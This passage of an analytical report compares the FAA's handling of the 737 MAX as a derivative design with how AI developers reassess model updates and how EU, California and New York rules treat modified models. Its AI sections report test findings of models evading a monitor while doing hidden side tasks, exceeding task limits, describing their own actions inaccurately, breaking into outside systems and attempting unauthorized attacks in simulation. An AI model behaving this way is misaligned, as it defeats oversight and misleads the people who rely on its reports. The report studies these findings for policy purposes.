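| Vertical tail area | 0% | 27% | 27% | 30% |
| Thrust | 58% | 47% | 109% | 45% |
| Takeoff weight | 26% | 40% | 66% | 45% |
| Criteria met, out of five | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

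Even the proposed test, with the original 1967 aircraft as the reference, would not have required a new certificate for the MAX. The MAX met the criteria for airframe and for thrust and weight, but the committee did not mark the systems criterion as met. Its entry for systems mentions new flight control functions and electrically signalled spoilers, then describes the changes to other systems as "evolutionary (not architecture)". MCAS presumably falls somewhere in that description, but it does not change the result.

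The test could also discourage manufacturers from updating the cockpit, the improvement the MAX most obviously lacked. The committee's examples of changes that would meet the systems criterion include combining separate systems into a highly integrated design, and they mention crew alerting among the functions involved. If Boeing had rebuilt the MAX's cockpit and systems along the lines of the 787's, the MAX might have met a third criterion and needed a new certificate. Because Boeing kept the old arrangement, the MAX met only two. Replacing the alerts alone might not have been extensive enough to count, but a manufacturer close to the limit would have a reason to leave its cockpit unchanged.

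The committee chose the thresholds using past approvals, design experience and "consideration of future certification projects". A test built this way will tend to confirm what the FAA has already allowed. Of the 37 entries in the table of non-substantial airliner and business jet projects, only three would meet three criteria. One entry meets only one, despite a new wing, new engines, new cockpit displays and full electronic flight controls. In answer to one of Congress's questions, the committee said that a change to an aircraft's systems, including its flight controls, would never be enough by itself to require a new certificate.

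### The industry's objection to stricter rules

The committee's members argued that a stricter rule could make flying less safe. A manufacturer might drop a plan to add a safety feature to an existing model if it had to certify the whole aircraft again. A new certificate would also bring newer limits on noise, emissions and fuel efficiency, and an old design might fail those even if its safety improvement was worthwhile. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association was particularly worried about older small aircraft, whose owners often fit more powerful engines, some of which help pilots climb clear of obstacles.

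This is a serious objection, and history supports part of it, since the FAA's predecessor relaxed the rules on new engines in the 1940s for similar reasons. But leniency allows manufacturers to make safety improvements without requiring them to, and the MAX is an awkward example for the industry. Boeing used the flexibility of the derivative route to avoid new alerts, and the aircraft got its additional alerting improvements only after pressure from foreign regulators and a law.

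To deal with the problem, the committee drafted a list of changes that would never require a new certificate:

- changes that correct unsafe conditions or improve safety under an existing FAA procedure
- changes needed to keep meeting environmental rules
- conversions for special uses, such as firefighting
- changes for which the manufacturer applies within five years of the new rule taking effect
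- "other changes found to be acceptable to the FAA"

The exception for safety improvements is sensible and would reduce the problem with cockpit upgrades. The last item is far too broad. The committee said it meant equipment required by new mandates, but its proposed wording contains no such limit, so the FAA could use it to excuse almost anything. The five-year transition is also long. If the rule took effect in 2028, manufacturers could keep applying under the old approach until 2033. Designs already past the threshold could continue to grow by up to 10 percent in measures such as weight and wing area.

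The committee submitted its report on 20 December 2024. Twelve members agreed with it as written, 11 agreed with comments, two did not submit ballots and nobody voted against it. Boeing was among those that agreed with comments. The near-unanimous vote is weak evidence that the rule is good, because the voters would all have to work under it or sell to companies that would.

In its comments, Textron Aviation, which makes Cessnas, complained that drafters had kept revising the text until days before the ballot, leaving members too little time for a full review. It warned that the literal wording might not match what members intended. Embraer thought the new rule and guidance were necessary but would probably be complicated and require thorough training. Ric Peri of the Aircraft Electronics Association found it odd that installing an autopilot could help make a change substantial.

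### The July 2026 addendum

In July 2025 the FAA asked the committee for more detail, mainly on definitions, the areas affected by a change, exceptions and record-keeping. The committee replied in the *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report*, dated 8 July 2026.

Much of it concerns the reference design. The committee had never liked using a reference separate from the immediate predecessor, because it feared that manufacturers would run out of room to develop their products. In 2024 it proposed letting a later version become a new reference even if it still met some older rules, as long as it achieved the safety aims of the newer ones. The foreign and US regulators refused, insisting that the whole aircraft meet the rules of a single date, without exception. The FAA committee accepted this in the addendum but won a concession on timing. It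 illustrated the compromise with three cases, each involving an aircraft whose heavier engine and larger fan alter its flight characteristics, much like the MAX.

In the simplest case, a manufacturer applies in February 2023 and proves that the whole aircraft meets the rules in force on that date. The FAA measures later changes against that aircraft instead of the original model.

In the next case, approval slips from December 2027 to December 2029. This moves the effective application date to February 2025, so newer rules apply, including the FAA's updated rule on system safety. The manufacturer meets the new rule for its engine controls and gets an exception for small adaptations of existing systems. Despite the delay, the aircraft can still become a reference design, but against the rules of February 2023.

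In the last case, a manufacturer applies in 2016 and gains approval in 2023 with exceptions to three rules on fire extinguishers and cargo compartments. After it changes the aircraft to meet all three and removes the exceptions, the improved version can become a reference.

The last case gives manufacturers good reason to update old parts, because removing exceptions allows them to make more changes later. The MAX had about 40 exceptions, so Boeing would have a lot of work to do before it qualified. The middle case is more worrying. It allows an exception from the system safety rule because the adaptations "do not add capacity or capability". MCAS did add a capability, so it should not have qualified, but the decision would depend on the manufacturer describing the system accurately, and Boeing had presented MCAS as an addition to speed trim.

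Some of the new definitions would favor manufacturers. FAA guidance says that a change needs a new certificate when "most" of the existing evidence no longer applies. The committee would raise this to "nearly all". The committee would also define a newer rule as impractical when complying with it would bring technical risk or effort beyond the intended change, without a matching gain in safety. This would remove the argument over dollar figures, but Boeing could easily have argued that new cockpit alerts went beyond the scope of fitting new engines.

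The committee also wanted the FAA to ignore later revisions of the rules when deciding whether a change is significant. Under the existing rule, the FAA considers those revisions, so a change to an old aircraft can count as more significant if standards have changed since its approval. The regulators had asked the committee to consider the effect of revised standards, and the addendum still shows the disagreement. They had also objected to the committee's earlier definition of the assumptions behind a certification because they thought it would let manufacturers reuse old data too freely. The committee replied that the regulators had misunderstood one of its terms, but it rewrote the definition.

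Other recommendations would have helped with the MAX. One is for the FAA to set up a process for public notice and comment on "impractical" exceptions, which nobody outside the FAA and Boeing could contest in 2014. Others would improve the public record of which rules an aircraft meets. In 2024 the committee had also proposed new questions for identifying affected areas, including whether a change to a system has any effect on an unchanged part of it. An engineer asked this about MCAS and the angle-of-attack sensor would find it hard to answer no. These changes to guidance might have done more to expose the flaw than the five-part test.

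Software remains a weak point. In its examples for helicopters, the FAA committee classed updates to avionics and cockpit software as not significant, reasoning that they "generally do not introduce new aircraft level hazards". It added that the way pilots interact with the aircraft must stay the same. The claim about hazards is probably true of most updates, but MCAS was software that did introduce such a hazard, and neither Boeing nor the FAA recognized how serious it was until an aircraft had crashed.

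The committee had 23 voting members by then, and again none voted against. Sixteen agreed with the addendum as written, six agreed with a comment or exception, and one, Piper, did not submit a ballot. The six were Boeing, Bombardier, Airbus Helicopters, the turboprop manufacturer ATR and two trade associations.

When the committee reported, the FAA had not adopted the five-part test, the fixed reference design or the list of exclusions. The addendum quotes the old wording of section 21.19 as the current rule, refers to the 2016 guidance as the edition in force, and sets out what should happen "if the FAA proceeds". To change the regulation, the FAA would first have to publish a proposal and allow time for public comment. It has moved faster on other matters, such as safety management systems and the updated system safety rule, which apply to manufacturers however they obtain a certificate.

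### The MAX 7 and MAX 10

The FAA approved the MAX 7 in August 2026 and the MAX 10 two months later, both by amending the certificate first issued in 1967. Under the five-part test, they would almost certainly have remained derivatives. Both have the enlarged wing and more than 45 percent more takeoff weight than the 737-100, so they meet the same two criteria as the MAX 8. Neither has the kind of new system architecture that would meet a third.

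The MAX 7 and MAX 10 followed the same certification route as the MAX 8, but took much longer. The MAX 8 first flew in January 2016, and the FAA certified it less than 14 months later. The MAX 7 first flew in March 2018 and waited more than eight years for certification. The MAX 10 first flew in June 2021 and waited more than five. Closer scrutiny explains only part of the difference, since the grounding and the Alaska Airlines blowout also disrupted Boeing's plans.

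The 2020 Act's requirements on safety-critical information and pilots' responses meant Boeing had more to show, and the paperwork was a major obstacle. In September 2022 the FAA told Boeing that it had accepted fewer than 10 percent of the MAX 7's system safety assessments and that about 70 percent were still under review or revision. The MAX 10 also needed the two alerting improvements that are now required on the rest of the MAX fleet.

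A fault in the engine anti-ice system further delayed the MAX 7. If pilots left the system on in dry air, it could overheat the engine's inlet, and pieces might break off and hit the aircraft. Boeing asked for a temporary exemption so that the FAA could approve the MAX 7 before it had a permanent fix. After objections in Congress, Boeing withdrew the request in January 2024 and agreed to develop the fix during certification. The MAX 8 and MAX 9, already in service with the same system, kept flying, with pilots instructed to turn the system off in dry air.

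## AI model updates and the safety testing they received

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, often release a new AI model as an improved version of one that people already use. The companies run most of the safety tests themselves, and each decides which of its earlier findings still apply. Their 2026 documents give enough detail for readers to follow some of those decisions.

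### How developers make and document a new version

A large language model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of text. In post-training, the developer trains it further to be an assistant that follows instructions and certain rules.

To make a new version, a developer can repeat the whole process, train an existing model further, or keep the weights and change the safeguards around them. OpenAI seems to have meant further training when it wrote about holding back large training runs for "future versions of Astra", its flagship model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, show how much safeguards can matter. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with software that blocks dangerous requests in fields such as biology and hacking. It offers Mythos, with fewer blocks,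 only to people and organizations it has vetted.

A system card describes a model's safety tests and explains the developer's decision to release it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. The company also publishes occasional risk reports that each cover all its models, and each system card explains how the new model changes the assessment in the latest risk report. Much of a system card is therefore a list of amendments to an earlier assessment.

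### How the two companies decide how much to test

Anthropic measures its models against the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which concerns catastrophic risks. A parallel framework covers its legal duties.

| Threshold | What it describes | Finding for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Treated as met, as a precaution |
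| CB-2 | The model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Not met |
| Autonomy 1 | People rely heavily on the model and give it access to sensitive systems, and it can act alone and conceal what it does | Applies, with risk rated low |
| Autonomy 2 | The model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Not met |

Testing therefore depends first on what the model can do, and only indirectly on how much it has changed. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, but for a model that does not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, it may skip the most laborious methods, such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. It may also spend less time determining whether a new model crosses a threshold if the safeguards for that threshold are already in place.

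This is a sensible way to limit intensive testing, though it relies on the lighter tests to reveal an unexpected jump in capability. The frontier is also an odd comparison for people moving from one version to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, described the model as an upgrade to Sonnet 4.6 that did not advance the company's frontier, since Anthropic already had more capable models. Anthropic still tested it under the policy and rated its alignment risk (the risk that it acts against people's intentions) as very low. But it rated the risk higher than for earlier Sonnet models, so customers who upgraded were getting a somewhat riskier model.

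OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, but below High in AI self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

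The levels affect which tests come next. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has sections on evaluations for the Critical level in cybersecurity and the High level in self-improvement, the next thresholds that its models might cross. A model can become much more capable while staying within the same level, so an unchanged rating is weak evidence that the model itself is unchanged.

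Capability levels are also a poor guide to whether a model has become less honest or more inclined to exceed its instructions. OpenAI addressed this separately for Astra, whose safety overview describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it internally, along with stricter isolation and monitoring. The company had tightened its controls after its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

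### Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic introduced the two configurations on 1 September as "a new large language model" that advances the frontier in coding and problem-solving. The training data runs to June 2026, the month Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the new model was probably trained on material that its predecessor was not. In its section on training, Anthropic did not state whether it had started from the weights of Mythos 5.

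Anthropic retested the model's knowledge of biological weapons and got results close to those for Mythos 5. On a virology test that includes images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, compared with 0.59 for Mythos 5 and an average of 0.22 for human experts. On two longer virology tasks it scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. These scores had little effect on the release, because Anthropic already treated its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities and had the safeguards in place.

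The decision on CB-2 was more consequential and relied more on human judgment. Anthropic asked specialists to try to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help and to rate that help from 0 to 4, with 4 meaning help equal to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Those who had also tried Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower, and no expert has yet given any Claude model a 4. Anthropic concluded that weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and errors that only a specialist would notice kept the model below the threshold.

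Participants generally used an earlier snapshot of the model from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards, because the normal version refuses many of these requests. Anthropic acknowledged that the flaws may be more pronounced in that snapshot than in the finished model. The finding is based on those flaws, and Anthropic wrote that the problem modestly reduced its confidence. The opening summary of the same chapter is wrong that all the evaluations used the final snapshot.

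To assess Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, Anthropic dropped a set of automated tests it had used on previous models. Recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them, so running them again would have revealed little. Anthropic relied instead on its staff's experience with the model and on newer measures. One of these, CoBench, tests whether a model can find the causes of real faults that Anthropic's engineers had to solve. Mythos 5.1 scored higher than Mythos 5 but slightly lower than Claude Opus 5, another recent model. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

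An outside group, METR, also examined the model's ability to do AI research. It had access for ten business days and ran a few tests, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It also found the model much better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 at a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly, though it suspected that Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks. METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Its work is a useful second opinion on the evidence but falls short of an independent assessment.

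The alignment assessment carried over the most reasoning. Anthropic's August risk report, which covered its models as of 15 July, had used a series of numbered claims to argue that catastrophic harm from misalignment was unlikely. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reviewed the claims and amended those that the new model affected. It left four claims unchanged, along with its analysis of the specific ways harm might occur.

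One amendment concerned the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In a test called LinuxArena, a model tries to complete a hidden side task without alerting a second model that monitors it. Mythos 5.1 did between 1.6 and 2.1 times as well as Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April. Anthropic replied that it had since strengthened its monitor. Mythos Preview had got past the older monitor 15 percent of the time. Mythos 5.1 got past the newer one 13.9 percent of the time when it could reason before acting, and 22 percent of the time when it could not.

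Anthropic concluded from this that the new model was not significantly better at undermining oversight than Mythos Preview had been when it was deployed. The first figure supports that, but the second is nearly 50% higher than the old one. Comparing the model together with its monitor is the right approach, because people's protection depends on both. The conclusion therefore would not hold if Anthropic used the model with a weaker monitor.

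By September, Anthropic's staff had also used Mythos 5.1 less than they had used Mythos 5 when the company wrote its August report, so Anthropic considered its evidence about the newer model's alignment somewhat weaker. The overall rating stayed at low. Anthropic had raised it from very low in August because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations that had recently come to light. That revision applied to models already in use, which shows that the rating a new version inherits can change after release.

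For hacking, Anthropic carried over evidence from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 answers when Anthropic's filters flag a request to Fable 5.1 as dangerous. The filters consistently triggered in every hacking evaluation Anthropic ran, so it concluded that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does, and published no separate hacking results for Fable 5.1. That conclusion depends on the filters working, because without them Fable 5.1 is the strongest model at hacking that Anthropic has released. Anthropic tested the filters and described getting past them as extremely difficult but not impossible.

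### GPT-6.1 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-range model, at the end of September. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes it as an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol that nearly matches GPT-6 Astra on coding, computer use and professional work, at a fifth of the price. GPT-6 Sol was only slightly older. OpenAI had added an appendix about it to the Astra system card a week earlier, on 22 September, according to the card's change log (OpenAI, 2026).

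Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives two of the safety results that OpenAI published.

| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a stress test of computer use | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get around a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.1 Sol failed less often than GPT-6 Sol to obey explicit restrictions and to admit that a search tool was broken. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance* quotes OpenAI as saying that none of the three models had tried to bypass an automated safety reviewer. OpenAI designed these tests to be difficult, so the 23.5 percent rate does not show how often the model ignores warnings in ordinary use. The improvement over GPT-6 Sol is still large enough to be convincing, provided OpenAI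 ran the same tests on both models.

The model's abilities had changed as well as its behavior. GPT-6.1 Sol more than doubled GPT-6 Sol's score on a test of scientific work and matched Astra on the coding test DeepSWE. Coding skill and hacking skill overlap, and OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical for hacking. A finding about GPT-6 Sol's hacking ability would therefore have been a poor guide to the new version, and Astra was the better comparison.

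### GPT-6.1 Astra

The day before GPT-6.1 Sol came out, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a larger model planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of a task and for telling users what work it had done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in evaluations of both.

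In some tests the model continued a project without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools when that was unsafe. In others it described its own actions inaccurately. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* distinguishes this model from the agent that found a way to reach a public chatbot on 20 September while OpenAI was training it offline.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had also become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up when a task gets hard. This improvement may be connected to the failures, because a model that persists through obstacles will sometimes persist when the obstacle is a deliberate limit. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Jain describing the choice as a trade-off.

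This is the clearest 2026 case of new testing changing a decision. If OpenAI had relied on its GPT-6 Astra test results, it would have released a model that was worse at obeying limits than the one it replaced. A capability threshold alone might not have stopped the release, because OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, with extra protections, after it reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

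The press coverage gave no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't easily tell how far below the standard the model fell. It is also unclear whether the standard is a fixed score or a comparison with the previous model. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol even though it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on both tests in the table above. OpenAI may mainly require each model to improve on its own predecessor, or it may accept more failures from a less capable model. Without figures for the shelved model, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

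Outsiders usually learn less about models a company holds back than about those it releases. Anthropic's August risk report covered two models that the company has no plans to release, identified only as Model 1 and Model 2. Anthropic also removed from the public version many of its measures of how much AI speeds up its own research. The company may have good reasons for the secrecy, but a collection of published system cards will overrepresent models that passed safety testing.

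On 22 September, less than three weeks after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had set up the earlier runs incorrectly. It updated some of the alignment evaluations at the same time. After the release, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, to carry out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for the same kind of fault, exceeding the limits of a task.

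Anthropic has also made corrections, though those for its previous Fable and Mythos models were mostly minor. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it corrected the model name on several charts and the reported setting at which Fable 5 did best on one benchmark.

### Version numbers and the size of a change

Anthropic's and OpenAI's version numbers do not reliably show how much a model has changed. Anthropic went from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 for a model that did not advance its frontier, and from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 for one that did. Even that advance was small on Anthropic's own capabilities index, where Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 and Mythos 5 scored 159.5, with overlapping error ranges. At OpenAI, an update that raised the version number by 0.1 doubled GPT-6 Sol's score on one scientific test.

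The type of document that a company publishes doesn't follow the numbering either, as OpenAI's releases over four months show.

| OpenAI models | Date in 2026 | Where OpenAI documented them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, updated under the same name | 6 August | A separate system card |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | An appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, updated under the same names | 7 October | A separate document |
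| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | An addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | A separate system card |

An addendum can still report plenty of testing. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has sections on medical answers, false statements, deceiving users and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. Many of the same headings appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers the October update. OpenAI evidently thought models were worth retesting even when their names stayed the same.

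In August, OpenAI put a more capable version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but left the July version running in Codex, its coding tool, and in ChatGPT Work. Both were called GPT-5.6 Sol, and the system card for the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes them by month of release. A test result for "GPT-5.6 Sol" from that summer is therefore ambiguous unless it comes with a date.

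## Rules for when an AI update needs a new assessment, compared with the MAX

Before Boeing could deliver the MAX, the FAA had to decide whether it was a changed 737 or a new aircraft. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have written rules on a similar question for AI, which is how much a developer can change a model before having to assess it again or publish a new report on it. The rules leave much of that decision to the developer.

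### The European Union's guidelines

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. The duties are heavier for models with "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). But it doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one.

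The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill that gap. For the original developer, a model begins with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities. Anything the developer does to it afterwards, before or after release, "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models". The Commission chose this approach because developers compress models, merge their weights and use large models to train smaller ones, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

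The Commission's earlier draft was stricter. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, explains that under the draft a developer's own modifications, including fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), could have created a new model.

In aviation terms, an AI developer can keep its certificate as long as it keeps the original airframe. But while a derivative aircraft inherits earlier approvals, a developer that keeps the "same model" must continue assessing that model's systemic risks for as long as it exists, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. Outsiders also can't always tell whether a release is a new model, as with Mythos 5.1.

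When a different company modifies the model, the Commission counts that company as a provider only if the modification leads to "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities ...". As a rough guide, that means the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations. Suppose a developer trained such a model with 10²⁶ operations. A modifier who knows this can use about 3.3 × 10²⁵ before becoming a provider. One who can't know it can use only a tenth as much, so modifiers have a good reason to ask for the figure.

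The same retraining can therefore create a new provider if an outside company does it, but change nothing if the original developer does. The Commission argued that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a large outside modification will change the risk, but can assess its own changes. This justifies treating the two differently only if the developer actually assesses its own changes.

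In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects those who modify a model to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. It also confirms that the guidelines are not legally binding, although it will base its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the rules. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

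### The code of practice and "similarly safe or safer" models

The detailed rules on reassessment are in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, though it isn't conclusive proof.

A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It must then update its report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, whenever it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". The code's examples include:

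- a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, for instance through further training
- access to new tools, or more computing power when the model answers
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- better testing methods that cast doubt on the original results

If a developer's deliberate change to the model triggers an update, the developer must finish a new full assessment before releasing the changed version. It does not have to repeat "parts of the model's previous systemic risk assessments that are still appropriate". Like the FAA's treatment of unaffected areas, this exception depends on someone judging correctly what the change did not affect.

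Signatories to the EU code must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. A developer can skip an update if the model's capabilities and behavior have not changed since the last report, much as the FAA rejected periodic reviews of aircraft parts that no change had affected. The developer can also skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month.

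Another exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The comparison applies to each systemic risk separately, and it relieves the developer of several duties:

| Duty | Relief for a "similarly safe or safer" model |
|---|---|
| Updating the report every six months | Not required, if the model qualifies on every identified risk |
| Giving outside evaluators free access after release | Not required for the risk in question |
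| Publishing a summary of the report | Not required |
| Having outside evaluators test the model | Not required |

The last row comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which summarizes an appendix to the code. Developers may also go without outside evaluators if they cannot find qualified ones after reasonable efforts.

To claim the relief, the developer must explain in its report to the AI Office why the reference model and the new model each meet the code's criteria. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the test is based partly on comparable benchmark scores. Such scores would be weak evidence about behavior that the benchmarks don't measure.

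The developer must still do the full assessment before release. Claiming similarity mainly lets it avoid scrutiny by outsiders, who would therefore find it harder to catch a mistaken claim. The MAX's exception from the alerting rule also avoided public comment. The AI Office does, however, receive the developer's justification.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to "frontier" models. According to National Law Review, these are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

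Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Every developer's report must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

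The section does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to publish a framework describing how it decides when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The FAA also left "substantial" without a clear definition, but the agency itself decided whether a change was substantial. Smaller developers must also report on substantial modifications, though the section doesn't require them to explain how they identify one.

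A large developer must follow its own framework, and it can't make materially false statements about whether it has done so, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It could loosen its definition after an awkward release, but it would have to publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original version did not require a transparency report, and the new requirement mirrors California's. New York State's *Transparency requirements* (2026) also use the phrase "substantially modified" and leave developers to explain how they apply it. New York differs slightly by requiring the framework to describe the developer's methods "in detail". The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the date still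 listed in New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) on 10 November.

The rules compare with the aviation rule as follows:

| Rule | What triggers it | What must happen | Who decides that it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed Product Rule | A significant or substantial change | The design meets current rules, or needs a new certificate | The FAA |
| EU guidelines | A new large pre-training run, or a large modification by another company | The company takes on a provider's duties | The company, subject to enforcement |
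| EU code | Grounds to think the safety case is materially undermined | A full new assessment, reusing parts that still hold | The developer, which reports to the AI Office |
| California and New York | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | A public report | The developer, under its own framework if it is large |

These provisions don't refer to aviation, so this report's comparisons with the MAX are inferences from the rules and the public record.

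### Small steps that add up

International regulators proposed a fixed reference design so that small changes to aircraft would not go unnoticed. California's and New York's laws have no equivalent because they refer to "an existing frontier model" without specifying which one. A developer could release ten updates, compare each with the one before it, and conclude that none was substantial.

New York does add up small updates when deciding whether a model counts as a frontier model. The state's *Definitions* (2026) adds the computing power used for any later fine-tuning and other material modifications to that used for the original training. If a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and then updated it three times using 10²⁵ operations each, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law would apply. But once a model has crossed the threshold, the running total doesn't affect when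 the developer must report again.

The EU code's six-monthly update is the best safeguard against gradual change, though it covers only a developer's most capable models. For outside modifiers, the Commission's guidelines apply the one-third limit to a single modification. Their section on modifiers does not address a series of smaller ones.

OpenAI's frequent releases in 2026 make it plausible that a run of small, unreported updates could produce a dangerous model. But the company published test results with each release, and there is no public evidence that this has happened. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders mostly learn about the updates that companies choose to announce.

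### An unchanged part that becomes dangerous

The MAX's angle-of-attack sensor kept its old approval even though its errors could now trigger MCAS. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by giving an unchanged model new tools, or using an old monitoring system to supervise a more capable model, without a new assessment.

Under the EU code, new tools or new uses can require a new assessment even if nobody has retrained the model, and developers are supposed to consider the software around the model as well as the model itself. The Joint Authorities Technical Review similarly recommended examining the areas that affect a change to an aircraft.

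The American laws are weaker here because they concern modified *models*. If a developer connected an unaltered model to customers' email and bank accounts, it could argue that it had nothing new to report because it had not modified the model. A large developer's framework should still cover the decision to deploy a model, but the duty to publish a report might not apply.

There is good evidence that this kind of dependence exists in AI. Anthropic's conclusions about Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 depended on its filters and monitor as well as on the model. But Anthropic tested these combinations and published the results, which Boeing and the FAA failed to do adequately for the sensor and MCAS. The evidence therefore supports the worry about this dependence, but not a claim that developers are ignoring it.

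### A redesign that nobody reassesses

Boeing made MCAS much more powerful in March 2016 without updating the certification plans. A signatory to the EU code that made a similar change would have to complete a new assessment before release, as long as it recognized that the change was material. The rule is demanding as written, but it applies only when someone has "reasonable grounds" for concern, and several people at Boeing who knew about the redesign didn't see how dangerous it was.

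The reporting provisions in California and New York require a large developer to summarize the assessments it carried out under its own framework, but not to run new ones. If the framework allows the developer to reuse old results for a modified model, the developer can comply by publishing a report that relies on them.

In both states, the reporting duty also begins when a model is deployed, which in New York means making it available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A company can therefore change a model used only by its own staff without publishing a new report. California partly covers this by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

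The closest documented AI case is much milder than the MCAS redesign. Anthropic disclosed that when its experts tested whether Mythos 5.1 could help with biological attacks, they mostly used an earlier snapshot, not the finished model. By contrast, OpenAI published new tests in October for two updated models whose names had not changed.

### The commercial value of calling a product the same

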